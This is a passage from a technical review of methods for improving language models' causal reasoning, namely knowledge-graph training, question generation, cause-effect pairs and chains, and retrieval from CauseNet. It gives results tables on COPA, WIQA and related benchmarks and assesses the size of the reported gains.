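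Models may also need only a modest number of examples to benefit. Training on the roughly 70,000 GLUCOSE sentences worked better than training on either set of ATOMIC triples, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from the number of facts. The result fits Hwang and colleagues' suggestion that models mostly learn from a graph how to express what they already know. The quality of the examples could matter too, since all of GLUCOSE's explanations are about causes.

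In the workshop version, training on all three groups of triples pushed BERT's COPA score below the 74.4% it reached without this training. Hosseini and colleagues tried the event triples alone only after seeing this drop, and the score rose to 79.2%. The drop disappeared in the version with eight seeds, so there is little reason to think that the social and physical triples do harm, though they seem to add nothing on COPA.

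### Why BCOPA-CE needed a prompt

Hosseini and colleagues' models at first scored close to 50% on BCOPA-CE because of the input format. The models received the premise and an answer, but not whether the question asked for a cause or an effect. No model can beat 50% on this test without that information.

Ordinary COPA had not exposed this problem. Han and Wang (2021), who introduced BCOPA-CE in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, fine-tuned models on COPA and then gave them a randomly chosen question type (cause or effect) for each test item. BERT-large's score fell from 69.5% to 69.0%, but it should have fallen to about 60% if the model had made full use of the question. RoBERTa-large's score fell from 86.3% to 82.8%, when it should have fallen to about 68%. On most COPA questions, then, a model can find the right answer by choosing the option that best fits the premise, whether as a cause or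 as an effect.

Hosseini and colleagues solved the problem by adding "It is because" or "As a result" to the input, and the BCOPA-CE scores in the table come from this version. BERT stayed near chance, at 54.7% with GLUCOSE. RoBERTa gained 5 to 10 points from graph training, perhaps because the sentences made from the graphs use similar connecting phrases and so train the model to tell whether a phrase introduces a cause or an effect. The same prompt didn't help on ordinary COPA. In the workshop version, BERT trained on event triples scored 77.9% with the prompt and 79.2% without it.

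Han and Wang got a larger improvement on BCOPA-CE without a graph. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for preferring an answer that had cause and effect in the wrong order. This raised BERT-large's score from 51.5% to 64.1% and RoBERTa-large's from 73.0% to 83.9%. It is apparently easier to teach a model to tell causes from effects by changing how it trains on the questions than by giving it more commonsense text.

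### Turning triples into multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions show a model wrong answers as well as right ones, which masked-word training never does. Hosseini and colleagues compare their models with a BERT model first trained on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that people wrote from ATOMIC events. It averaged 80.1% on COPA, about the same as their best BERT. In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) automated the writing of such questions, so that a whole graph could become training material.

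Each triple's first item and relation become the question, and its second item becomes the right answer. Two false answers come from other triples with the same relation, so they have the right form. A program rejects a false answer if the triple it comes from shares a keyword with the question, or if the graph lists that answer as a right one. One question made from ATOMIC says that Robin takes the fifth (refuses to testify) and asks what Robin wanted as a result. The right answer is to withhold information, and the false ones are to go to the cinema and to hear what they think. About 535,000 training questions came from ATOMIC, and 157,000 came from a mixture of ConceptNet and other general resources.

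To score an answer, the program joins it to the question as one sentence, hides the tokens one at a time, and averages the penalties. It then picks the answer with the lowest average. During training, there is a loss unless the right answer scores lower than each false one by at least a set margin. With a margin of 1, a right answer that scores 2.1 and a false one that scores 2.4 give a loss of 0.7, because the gap is only 0.3. The loss would be zero if the false answer scored 3.1 or more. Training on cause-effect pairs uses a similar ranking, but the statements come from text that mentions causes explicitly.

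Ma and colleagues tested the models zero-shot on five sets of questions. They left out COPA because they preferred larger tests. Of the five, aNLI is the closest to a causal test. The model is given the beginning and end of a story and must work out what happened in between. SocialIQA covers motives and reactions, PhysicalIQA covers handling objects, and CommonsenseQA covers general facts from ConceptNet. In WinoGrande, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to.

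| RoBERTa-large | aNLI | CommonsenseQA | PhysicalIQA | SocialIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untreated | 65.5% | 45.0% | 67.6% | 47.3% | 57.5% |
| masked-word training on ATOMIC | 62.9% | 43.8% | 65.8% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| questions from ATOMIC | 70.8% | 64.2% | 72.1% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| questions from ConceptNet and others | 70.0% | 67.9% | 72.0% | 54.8% | 59.4% |
| fine-tuned on each test's own questions | 85.6% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.3% |
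| people | 91.4% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

Training on the questions raised scores on all five tests, though they stayed well below those of a model fine-tuned on each test. Masked-word training on the same ATOMIC material raised only the SocialIQA score and lowered the other four, so ATOMIC's facts are not enough by themselves. Practice in choosing between answers must account for part of the gain, and probably for much of the 19 points that ATOMIC questions added on CommonsenseQA, which was built from a different graph. These findings are consistent with the COPA results, because Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on COPA afterwards, while Ma and colleagues did not fine-tune on the tests.

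SocialIQA provides the best evidence that the content of the graph matters too. Both sets of questions give practice in choosing answers, but training on the ATOMIC set led to a score 8.3 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the ATOMIC set is over three times as large and SocialIQA's questions follow ATOMIC's nine relations. However, Ma and colleagues kept the facts behind SocialIQA's development and test questions out of the training data, so the model could not simply have memorised the answers.

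The method's weak point is its false answers. Five researchers tried a sample of the ATOMIC questions and got 78.0% right, well above the 45.9% for RoBERTa without the graph training but low for questions about everyday life. Some of the "false" answers were true, because no graph lists every right answer. Choosing harder questions made this worse. When Ma and colleagues kept only the questions that were difficult for a model, many of those left had "false" answers that were also correct, and the CommonsenseQA score fell from 64.2% to 46.4%.

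### Later versions of the method

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CAR*, tried to fix the false answers. In a sample of 300 questions made by the original method, 45.7% had a false answer that was also plausible, such as having a drink after a game of football. Their program groups events into broader categories, so that a bar and a casino both count as entertainment places. It then avoids taking false answers from events in the same category as the question's event, which cut the share of faulty questions to 22.7%. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer model about the same size as RoBERTa-large. It averaged 71.8% over the five tests when trained on the original questions and 73.3% when trained on the improved ones. Adding triples about the broader categories raised the average to 73.9%. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 70.2%.

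Training raised DeBERTa's average score from 45.6% to 71.8%, but most of that 26-point rise may not reflect new knowledge. Random guessing would average 40.7%, and before the training DeBERTa did worse than guessing on PhysicalIQA, so it evidently could not yet use this way of scoring answers.

More questions helped in these experiments, unlike in the COPA experiments with ATOMIC 2020, but the extra facts had to suit the method. DeBERTa averaged 71.4% with questions from ATOMIC-10X, a graph generated by GPT-3, and did no better than with questions from ATOMIC. Wang and colleagues think many of GPT-3's statements are so general that they fit almost any event, so they work poorly as the wrong options in a question.

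*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had more success with text written by language models. It used ChatGPT to generalise ATOMIC's events and Llama 2 to generate new examples of each generalisation. For instance, it generalised "enjoys exercising in the gym" to "a healthy lifestyle", then produced the new example "goes on a balanced diet". This process produced 6.18 million new triples, and other models filtered out the implausible ones. DeBERTa's average rose to 75.1%. A model with about 5 billion parameters reached 69.4%, compared with 66.9% when its questions came from ATOMIC alone. *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024) extended the method from single triples to questions that combine several.

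The newest version tries to correct reporting bias with images. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) give the example of buttering toast. A model trained on questions from ATOMIC gets this wrong, apparently because text seldom mentions that butter is too solid to dip toast into. Their system generates or looks up an image for each question and combines a score from the image with the usual score from the text. DeBERTa averaged 77.9% this way, the best result in this line of work so far, but only a small part of the improvement comes from the graph. With questions and generated images based on ATOMIC alone, the average was 74.7%, less than a point above the 2023 result. The rest of the improvement came from adding two collections of questions about real photographs and removing implausible items.

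Park and colleagues also report that their model, with fewer than a billion parameters, beats GPT-4, which averaged 65.0%. They took that figure from the 2024 paper, where GPT-4 scored 43.0% on CommonsenseQA and the older ChatGPT scored 74.5%. That gap suggests a problem with how GPT-4 was prompted or scored. The general-purpose models in the comparison all date from 2023 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how graph-trained models compare with current ones.

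## The case for training on cause-effect pairs and chains

Masked-word training gives a model no practice in rejecting false claims such as "Factories cause toothache". Some researchers think a model needs this practice to answer causal questions, so they train models to classify pairs of events as causal or not.

In *CausalBERT*, Li and colleagues took pretrained versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, and trained them further on cause-effect pairs. They then tested the models on seven datasets, either directly or after fine-tuning them on a dataset's own questions.

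### Where the pairs come from

The true pairs came from five sources:

- 100,000 or 1 million of the clause pairs in CausalBank, which come from web sentences with words such as "because".
- 22,000 phrase pairs from the Causes relation in ConceptNet.
- 558,000 word pairs from compact expressions on the web. "Virus-caused infection" gives (virus, infection), and "sleep-inducing pills" gives (pills, sleep).
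- 1.96 million word pairs from a version of CausalNet, an older resource that has nothing to do with CauseNet.
- 120,000 word pairs that a separate program had learned to match by studying CausalBank.

CausalNet is by far the noisiest, because its builders linked every content word in a cause to every content word in the effect. In *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect*, Li and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a storm that caused a tremendous amount of damage on the landing beaches. It yields the pair (storm, damage), but also (storm, tremendous) and (storm, landing).

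For each true pair, a program makes two false ones by replacing the cause or the effect with one picked at random from another pair. For example, (I lost my phone, I am very sad) might become (I lost my phone, many deaths). The method takes little effort, but most of its false pairs are easy to spot because the two halves are unrelated. The program also never reverses a true pair, so the model isn't trained to reject the claim that sadness made someone lose a phone.

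A model could therefore do well in this training by learning which things go together. Much newer models also seem to rely on association. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, questioned nine language models about causal links that the models had written themselves, and concluded that the models judged the links mainly by association.

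### Two ways to score the practice

For yes-or-no tests, Li and colleagues used a classification loss. The model gives each pair a probability *p* of being causal. The loss is −log *p* for a true pair, as in masked-word training, and −log(1 − *p*) for a false one, so a false pair given a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 0.36. With two false pairs for every true one, a model that always answered "no" would be right two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues reweighted the losses to correct for this imbalance, and found the correction crucial on pairs of single words.

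For multiple-choice tests they used a ranking loss like that of Ma and colleagues, except that the true pair should get the higher score:

loss = max(0, *m* − *f*(true) + *f*(false))

Here *f* is the model's score for a pair and *m* is the margin. The first version of CausalBERT set *m* to 0.3, so a true pair scored 0.6 and a false pair scored 0.5 give a loss of 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2.

A ranking loss suits COPA because the wrong answers are usually possible, only less plausible than the right ones. *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility* (Li, Chen and Van Durme, 2019) compares it with a classification loss. One COPA question asks why a girl landed in the pool, and the options are that she jumped off the diving board or that she ran on the pool deck. BERT-base gave these options scores of 0.972 and 0.028 after training with the classification loss, and 0.520 and 0.480 after training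 with the ranking loss. The second pair is more sensible, since people who run beside pools do fall in. Changing only the loss raised BERT-base's COPA accuracy from 73.4% to 75.4%, but that is a difference of ten questions out of 500 and could be luck.

### Forgetting

New training changes the same weights that hold what a model learned earlier, so it can damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This may have affected the first version of CausalBERT. Training on 40,000 CausalBank pairs raised BERT-base from 75.4% to 78.6% on COPA, but training on more pairs gave lower scores. In *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect*, Li and colleagues suspect that the causal data had begun to overwhelm the benefits of pre-training.

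The later version adds a penalty meant to keep the model close to its original weights, following Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*. Ideally the model would go on practising its original task, but the original text is often unavailable or too large. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the loss on that text. Pre-training ends near a minimum of the loss, where a small change to a weight costs little and the cost grows with the square of the change. Some weights matter more than others, but finding out which would again take the original text, so the method treats them all alike:

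penalty = ½ γ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight after pre-training, θᵢ is its current value, and γ sets how strict the penalty is. With γ at 5,000, the value Chen and colleagues used, moving one weight by 0.01 costs 0.25 and moving it by 0.02 costs 1.0. They phase the penalty out as training goes on, and it improved BERT-base by 1.1 points on average over eight general language tests. (The formula printed in *CausalBERT* penalises large weights, not changed ones, though Li and colleagues describe its purpose as staying near the pre-trained model.)

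A more direct remedy, which the CausalBERT experiments did not include, is to mix some of the original text into the new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting, and that a language model can write an approximate substitute for the original text. It also suggests that a small model trained on a great deal of text may have no spare capacity, so it can learn new facts only by overwriting old ones.

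### Results on COPA

Li and colleagues trained six models on 100,000 CausalBank pairs and then fine-tuned them on either COPA or Balanced COPA, the version that removes word cues from the training questions. Both columns show scores on COPA's test half.

| Model | COPA: untreated → with pairs | Balanced COPA: untreated → with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 74.5% → 78.6% | 76.3% → 78.6% |
| BERT-large | 77.8% → 79.3% | 80.0% → 80.6% |
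| RoBERTa-base | 80.5% → 85.4% | 81.3% → 83.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.3% → 90.9% | 90.2% → 90.5% |
| ALBERT-large | 80.1% → 82.1% | 79.7% → 81.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 92.1% → 92.6% | 92.3% → 93.5% |

All twelve scores went up. That is unlikely to be pure luck, even though most of the gains are too small to mean much individually and all come from the same 500 questions.

Stronger models gained less. RoBERTa-base gained 4.9 points on COPA, or about 25 questions, while RoBERTa-large gained 0.6 and ALBERT-xxlarge 0.5, which is two or three questions each. The stronger models had fewer errors left to correct, but that explains only part of the difference, because training on pairs removed a quarter of RoBERTa-base's errors and only about 6% of the errors of the two strongest models. These two had probably already learned most of what the pairs contain, which makes such pairs less promising for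 today's far larger models. BERT-large fits the pattern less well, since it started below RoBERTa-base and still gained only 1.5 points.

Without graph training, RoBERTa-large's score of 90.3% is also higher than that of any graph-trained model in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments. This is further evidence that steadier fine-tuning explains much of their gain.

### The zero-shot score

ALBERT-xxlarge scored 86.4% on COPA after training on CausalBank's cause-effect pairs, without fine-tuning on COPA questions. This was higher than the scores of several fine-tuned models, and Li and colleagues take it as evidence that CausalBank is rich in causal knowledge. However, they don't report zero-shot scores for the models without training on the pairs.

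Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, provide one for RoBERTa-large. They scored answers much as Ma and colleagues did, but joined the premise to each answer with "because" or "so" and hid words only in the premise. Hiding one word at a time gave 74.0%, and also hiding runs of up to four words gave 80.0%. The 80.0% is the best result from several settings they compared on the test questions, so it slightly overstates how well the method works.

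RoBERTa-large trained on 100,000 pairs scored 82.2%, so the pairs may have added about two points, or 11 questions. Li and colleagues list a second RoBERTa-large trained on CausalBank that scored only 77.8%, but they don't say how many pairs were used. ALBERT-xxlarge has no such comparison, so much of its 86.4% could come from knowledge it had from the start.

### Harder questions

The benefit nearly disappears on CausalQA (questions from Yahoo! Answers) and CosmosQA (questions about blog posts). Li and colleagues also tried two protections against forgetting: the penalty on changed weights and K-Adapter, which stores new knowledge in separate added weights.

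| Test and model | Untreated | With pairs | Pairs and penalty | Pairs and K-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalQA, BERT-large | 38.5% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
| CausalQA, RoBERTa-large | 39.5% | 37.8% | 39.8% | 36.8% |
| CosmosQA, BERT-large | 66.5% | 67.6% | not reported | 65.5% |
| CosmosQA, RoBERTa-large | 80.7% | 81.0% | not reported | 80.8% |
| CosmosQA, ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.0% | 85.8% | not reported | not reported |

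RoBERTa-large got worse on CausalQA, and Li and colleagues think forgetting may be the cause. With the penalty, the model scored only 0.3 points above its baseline, a gain of about two of the roughly 600 test questions. Li and colleagues say that both protections against forgetting led to consistent improvements. K-Adapter helped BERT, but with RoBERTa it gave the lowest CausalQA score in the table.

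They suggest that judging pairs is too simple to help much with CosmosQA, where a model must understand the passage and the question before it can reason about cause and effect. They tested this by removing the passage, so that the model had to rely on what it already knew. RoBERTa-large then gained 1.8 points from the pairs instead of 0.3, which fits their explanation. But BERT-large gained 0.4, less than the 1.1 it gained with the passage, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

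### Pairs written by risk and security experts

The largest gains came on yes-or-no questions about pairs. Hassanzadeh, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, in *Answering Binary Causal Questions Through Large-Scale Text Mining*, compiled three of these sets for risk analysis:

- NATO-SFA has 59 causal pairs from a NATO report on long-term security trends. In one, rising regional tensions cause increased defence spending.
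- Risk Models has 368 causal pairs from diagrams that analysts drew for a decision-support system. In one, rising unemployment causes growing social tension.
- CE Pairs has 160 causal pairs that seven people found in news and other documents. In one, an OPEC agreement to raise production quotas causes low oil prices.

Each set also has an equal number of random pairings that count as non-causal. The fourth set, SemEval, consists of word pairs such as "vaccine" and "fever". The table gives the best result among earlier methods and the best among CausalBERT models.

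| Set | F1, earlier methods | F1, CausalBERT | Accuracy, earlier methods | Accuracy, CausalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 71.8% | 84.2% | 73.4% | 84.4% |
| Risk Models | 66.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| NATO-SFA | 68.2% | 84.0% | 66.9% | 82.2% |
| CE Pairs | 67.1% | 80.2% | 57.5% | 78.4% |

F1 rose by 12 to 16 points over earlier methods, even though the training pairs came from general web text and ConceptNet. But the earlier methods were weak baselines. They had no labelled pairs to learn from, and mostly counted how often phrases occur together, or in causal sentences, in about 180 million news headlines and snippets. On the three risk and security sets, they scored little better than the 66.7% that comes from answering "yes" every time. One of them used BERT, but only to measure sentence similarity. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how much the causal content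 of the pairs contributed.

The CausalBERT scores are also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used these sets to guide the training. They checked the models on them every 50 or 300 training steps, then reported the best results from many combinations of model and source. NATO-SFA has only 118 pairs, so each one changes accuracy by 0.8 points. The earlier methods had a similar advantage, since Hassanzadeh and colleagues also chose their cut-off scores by looking at the answers. This kind of selection could explain several points of accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain a 20-point rise.

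The results for single sources suggest that a model mostly learns to handle the kind of pair it was trained on. RoBERTa-base trained only on CausalBank clauses reached an F1 of 75.6% on Risk Models but predicted "yes" for every SemEval word pair. When trained only on the 558,000 word pairs from compact expressions, it reached 82.4% on SemEval and 66.9% on Risk Models. Adding the noisy CausalNet pairs to those word pairs cut the SemEval score to 69.5%. The number of pairs mattered much less than their form and quality. Using ten times as many CausalBank pairs usually changed F1 by less than two points.

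### Why true links can make a false chain

Cause-effect pairs leave out the steps between a cause and a distant effect. In an example from Allein and colleagues, climate change leads to flooding through excessive rainfall. Researchers could fill in such steps by joining a graph's triples end to end, then train a model on the resulting chains.

But A can cause B, and B can cause C, without A causing C. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *ReCo*, describe two common reasons:

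- **Threshold effect:** A does not produce enough of B to cause C. Swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration. A swimmer, however, swallows tens of millilitres, and dehydration takes hundreds.
- **Scene drift:** B means different things in the two links. Playing a video game can cause a dispute, and a dispute can cause a red card, but only if the dispute takes place on a football pitch.

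CauseNet is prone to both errors because it merges identical phrases and records neither amounts nor conditions. Xiong and colleagues took 1,400 five-event chains from it and had three people mark where each chain first broke, and why. Of the 224 chains in the test set, 164 held for three events and 105 for four. The published scores imply that 55, about a quarter, held for all five. Most long chains from this graph are therefore wrong, even if every link in them is true.

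ReCo tries to filter out the broken chains. It represents each link's unstated amounts and setting as a vector, and during training it learns to do this using the sentence the link came from. It then compares the vectors of neighbouring links to compute a scene-drift score, α. It multiplies its threshold estimate by (1 − α), because comparing amounts makes sense only within one scene. A further loss term trains it to keep its probabilities consistent. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to no scene drift and 0.8 to no threshold effect, it should assign their product, 0.72, to the chain being reliable.

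ReCo classified 71.8% of the English test chains and part-chains correctly, compared with 69.2% for ordinary BERT and 65.7% for a program that labelled every chain reliable. Of the chains ReCo accepted, 26% were still unreliable.

### What the chains added

Xiong and colleagues then trained BERT-base to distinguish real pairs or chains from ones in which a random event had replaced one of the original events. They compared training on pairs, unfiltered chains and chains filtered by ReCo, all taken from the same set of CauseNet chains.

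| Test | Untreated | Pairs | Unfiltered chains | Filtered chains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 73.8% | 74.0% | 74.2% | 75.4% | 8 of 500 questions |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.71% | 54.87% | 55.04% | 55.12% | 5 of 1,221 questions |
| BECauSE 2.1 | 79.17% | 81.94% | 83.33% | 83.80% | 10 of 216 pairs |
| Event StoryLine (F1) | 66.84% | 68.08% | 69.05% | 70.66% | 3.8 points of F1 |

The order is the same on every test, which fits the view that models learn more from chains than from pairs, and more from reliable chains than from unreliable ones. However, the gains on COPA and CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance. Filtering, which is ReCo's own contribution, raised the score by six questions on COPA and one on CommonsenseQA. The unfiltered chains also gave the model more training examples than the pairs did, so their small advantage may come from the extra examples rather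 than the chaining.

The gains are clearer on BECauSE and Event StoryLine. Both test whether a model can identify if one event in a text caused another, a task that closely resembles its training. CausalBERT shows the same pattern, with large gains on judging pairs and small gains on questions that require more than that. The small amount of training data may also have limited the results, since 1,400 chains contain at most 5,600 links and the full CauseNet has over 11 million.

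Broken chains are a problem for larger models too. *Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and other models of its generation on questions about the long-term results of an event. GPT-4o chose the end of a sound chain in 80.6% of the simplest questions, but its score fell to 48.4% on questions where one of the wrong options was the end of a chain with a fault such as scene drift. Some of this difficulty may come from the questions themselves, which a smaller OpenAI model wrote. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 49.8% on the same set, slightly more than GPT-4o, which would be surprising if the questions measured only reasoning quality.

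## The case for looking up causal facts at answer time

Training stores knowledge in a model's weights, where nobody can read it and where learning new facts can damage old ones. Supporters of retrieval prefer to keep the facts in the graph, so that the model has to use them but doesn't have to memorise them.

People can also check such a fact against its source and correct it. A single edit can remove CauseNet's false claim that vaccination causes autism, or add a cause discovered since 2012, the year its web pages date from. Changing what a trained model has learned is much harder. But retrieval works only if a program finds a relevant fact and the model uses it, and both have proved difficult.

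### From a question to five facts

Dalal and colleagues combined CauseNet with RoBERTa-base and tested it on COPA and WIQA. Take the COPA question about factories, whose premise is that air pollution in the city worsened. Their program selects facts for it in four steps:

1. It lists the words and noun phrases in the premise, reduces them to their dictionary forms and joins each phrase into a single unit. This premise gives units such as "pollution", "air_pollution" and "city".
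2. It treats the causes and effects in CauseNet the same way, so that "rising sea levels" becomes "rise_sea_level".
3. It retrieves every triple whose cause and effect are both on the list.
4. It ranks these triples by frequency and keeps the top five.

Under these rules, the program would miss the facts that Dalal and colleagues use to explain the idea. To save computing time, it searches only the premise, and "factory" appears only in the answers, so the triple (factory, causes, pollution) doesn't qualify. The program could find a triple linking the city to air pollution, but that would fit both answers equally well. This problem affects COPA in general, since a triple drawn entirely from the premise rarely contains information about the options.

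The method suits WIQA better because each question names both a change and its possible effect. One question is how more ash clouds would affect environmental disturbances, and a triple linking the two would be directly relevant.

### Sentences or vectors

The simplest way to supply a fact is as a sentence. The program turns the pair (human_activity, climate_change) into "Human activity causes climate change" and adds that sentence to the end of the input. RoBERTa then processes it like any other text.

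Dalal and colleagues also tried turning each fact into a vector. RoBERTa condenses the question into 768 numbers. The program attaches the vectors of up to five facts, filling any empty places with zeros, and a small extra network chooses the answer.

One kind of vector comes from the skip-gram method, which normally learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Sharp and colleagues adapted it to predict effects from causes instead. In the later version by Dalal and colleagues, each phrase has one vector as a cause and another as an effect, and the model learns to tell true pairs from random ones. The average of the two vectors, 256 numbers long, represents the fact.

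The other kind comes from TransE, a method from 2013 that treats a relation as a movement from one point to another:

cause + relation ≈ effect

Suppose "factory" is at (0.2, 0.5) and the relation "causes" is (0.3, −0.1). Their sum is (0.5, 0.4). If "pollution" is at (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.1 away from that sum, so the triple (factory, causes, pollution) looks true. If "toothache" is at (−0.6, 0.9), it is 1.2 away, so the claim that factories cause toothache looks false. Training moves the points to shorten the distance for true triples and lengthen it for random ones. The real vectors have 100 numbers instead of two.

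TransE has a weakness here because every triple in CauseNet has the same relation. Factories and volcanoes both cause pollution, so their vectors must both lie close to "pollution" minus "causes", and therefore close to each other. Dalal and colleagues then represent a fact by the average of its three vectors, (*c* + *r* + *e*)/3. If training has succeeded and *c* + *r* ≈ *e*, this average is roughly 2*e*/3. It identifies the effect but is nearly the same for each of its causes, which is unhelpful when the question asks for a cause.

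### Results on COPA and WIQA

The models were trained on Balanced COPA or on WIQA's own training questions. The last column covers WIQA questions about changes that the accompanying paragraph does not mention.

| Facts supplied as | COPA | COPA, hard subset | WIQA | WIQA, outside changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (untreated) | 53.0% | 58.4% | 67.0% | 42.1% |
| skip-gram vectors | 57.8% | 58.4% | 65.0% | 41.4% |
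| TransE vectors | 59.2% | 62.3% | 74.0% | 55.2% |
| sentences | 59.0% | 62.3% | 80.0% | 67.7% |

The best COPA score is 6.2 points above that of the untreated model, or 31 of the 500 test questions. On the hard subset the gain is 12 of 310. (The untreated model did little better than guessing, so it may not be a fair comparison.)

The program found facts for only 160 of the COPA test questions (32%). If the facts alone produced the gain, all 31 extra right answers should be among these 160, and accuracy on them would have risen by about 19 points. On the other 340, retrieval gave the model no extra information. If the gain was spread evenly, about 10 of the extra right answers would be among the 160 and 21 among the 340. Most of the gain would then have come from something else, such as a luckier training run or the extra network. Separate scores for questions with and without facts would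 show which is closer to the truth, but Dalal and colleagues report only the combined scores.

They report that the three versions with facts correctly answered, on average, 36% of the questions that the untreated model had missed, but tossing a coin would get half of them right. The untreated model missed 235 questions, so the versions with facts corrected about 85 on average. Since the average net gain was only 28, these versions must also have missed more than 50 questions that the untreated model got right.

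The evidence from WIQA is stronger. Adding sentences raised the score by 13 points, or about 390 questions, which is far too large a gain to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. The result came close to the 82.1% scored by QUARTET, then the best system, which was trained on supporting sentences that people had marked. The gain was largest on questions about changes from outside the paragraph, where outside knowledge should help most. The program also found facts for a larger share of the questions (55%).

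It is less clear what the model learned from these facts. CauseNet doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, so its triples can suggest that two things are connected, but not whether the answer is "more" or "less". Without the added facts, the model got 92.5% of the "no effect" questions right and did badly on the others, so it probably chose "no effect" too often. Adding a sentence about a causal link may have corrected this, and the mere presence of a sentence could have been a clue that "no effect" was wrong.

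Facts worked much better as sentences than as skip-gram vectors. The vectors lowered the WIQA score by two points overall, and from 64.0% to 54.0% on questions about changes mentioned in the paragraph. On COPA, their whole gain of 24 questions came from the easy subset. Sentences probably worked better because RoBERTa had already been trained on sentences and could compare the words of the fact with those of the question. The vectors were added only after RoBERTa had condensed the question, and the extra network had to learn to interpret them from the training questions. COPA provided only about 850 of these.

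### Choosing relevant facts

A fact can share words with a text and still be irrelevant to it. In *ComFact*, Gao, Hwang and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens when a program looks up facts from ATOMIC 2020 for lines of dialogue and stories. In one dialogue somebody says "good luck", and word matching finds the fact that good is used for destroying evil. Word matching can also miss relevant facts. For example, "studying medicine" implies going to college, but the two phrases share no words.

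Their program collected facts by matching words and by comparing sentence vectors to find phrases with similar meanings. Two crowdworkers then judged whether each fact was relevant, seeing more of the surrounding text if they were unsure or disagreed. Both workers considered the fact clearly relevant for 17% to 32% of word matches, depending on the collection of texts, and for 22% to 35% of matches by meaning. Most of the facts a simple search finds are therefore distractions.

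Models trained on these judgements beat the simple methods at selecting facts by an average of 34.6 points of F1, but still did worse than people. Their better selection also improved a dialogue program's replies by an average of 9.8%. Conversations differ from causal questions, so the exact figures may not carry over, but Dalal and colleagues also suspect that irrelevant triples caused some of their model's errors on WIQA.

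Searching by meaning can also fail on causal questions, because the text most similar to a cause often describes another event of the same kind. Shin, Choi and Hwang (2025), in *Causal Retrieval via Semantic Regularization*, give the example of a sulfide explosion in a factory. The correct effect was that the workers suffered eye irritation and suffocation, but an ordinary search model returned a sentence about a production facility that caught fire in 2003. Of 50 sampled failures, 44% were of this kind.

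Their own search model, Cawai, learns from cause-effect pairs to place each cause near its effect. For each cause *c* with effect *e*, it minimises

loss = −log [exp(*s*(*c*, *e*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*c*, *e*ⱼ))]

where *s* is the similarity of two vectors and the sum runs over all the effects in a batch of 64 pairs. The loss is low only if the true effect is closer to the cause than the other effects are. A second loss works in the opposite direction, from effect to cause. Further terms keep each vector close to the one that an unchanged copy of the original model gives, so that learning about causes doesn't erase the meanings of words. In one version, leaving those terms out cut the share of correct first results from 20.4% to 11.5%.

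Shin and colleagues hid e-CARE's effects among two million sentences from Wikipedia. The search model BGE-M3 ranked the right effect first for 22.1% of causes, and its Cawai version for 32.1%. Both had trained on the same pairs, so the improvement came from the way Cawai uses them. On causal questions from the web, the share of correct first results rose from 5.8% to 15.7% on one set and fell from 18.1% to 15.3% on another, where questions and answers often share words. These experiments measured whether the search found the right text, not whether a language model then gave better answers.

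*CausalRAG* (2025) builds causal graphs and traces their links while searching for text, and reports better results than ordinary retrieval for large language models. In *CALM*, Dalal (2025) tested about 5,400 machine-written descriptions of causal systems, both as training material and as facts to look up.

### Following paths through CauseNet

Answering a question sometimes takes a chain of triples rather than a single one. Blübaum and Heindorf built a system that searches for such chains in the high-precision version of CauseNet, which has 80,223 different causes and effects. It answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether pneumonia causes anemia. Trying every path soon takes a lot of computation, so they trained an agent, a small neural network that chooses which links to follow.

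The agent starts at the cause. At each step it gives every neighbouring item a probability, based on the question, the path so far and the sentence each link came from. It learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it receives a reward of 1 if it finishes at the effect and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent almost never reaches the effect, so it first learns to imitate paths found by exhaustive search. All the training questions have the answer "yes", because CauseNet contains no negative statements.

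To answer a new question, the agent keeps the 50 most probable paths. A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so steps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.06. The agent answers "yes" if any of these paths reaches the effect and "no" otherwise. The table shows results for paths of up to three steps on questions that people typed into a search engine and on the SemEval word pairs.

| | Search-engine questions | SemEval word pairs |
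|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the agent | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy of exhaustive search | 58.9% | 75.1% |
| Accuracy of always answering "yes" | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Items the agent visits per question | 27 | 29 |
| Items exhaustive search visits per question | 3,339 | 3,687 |

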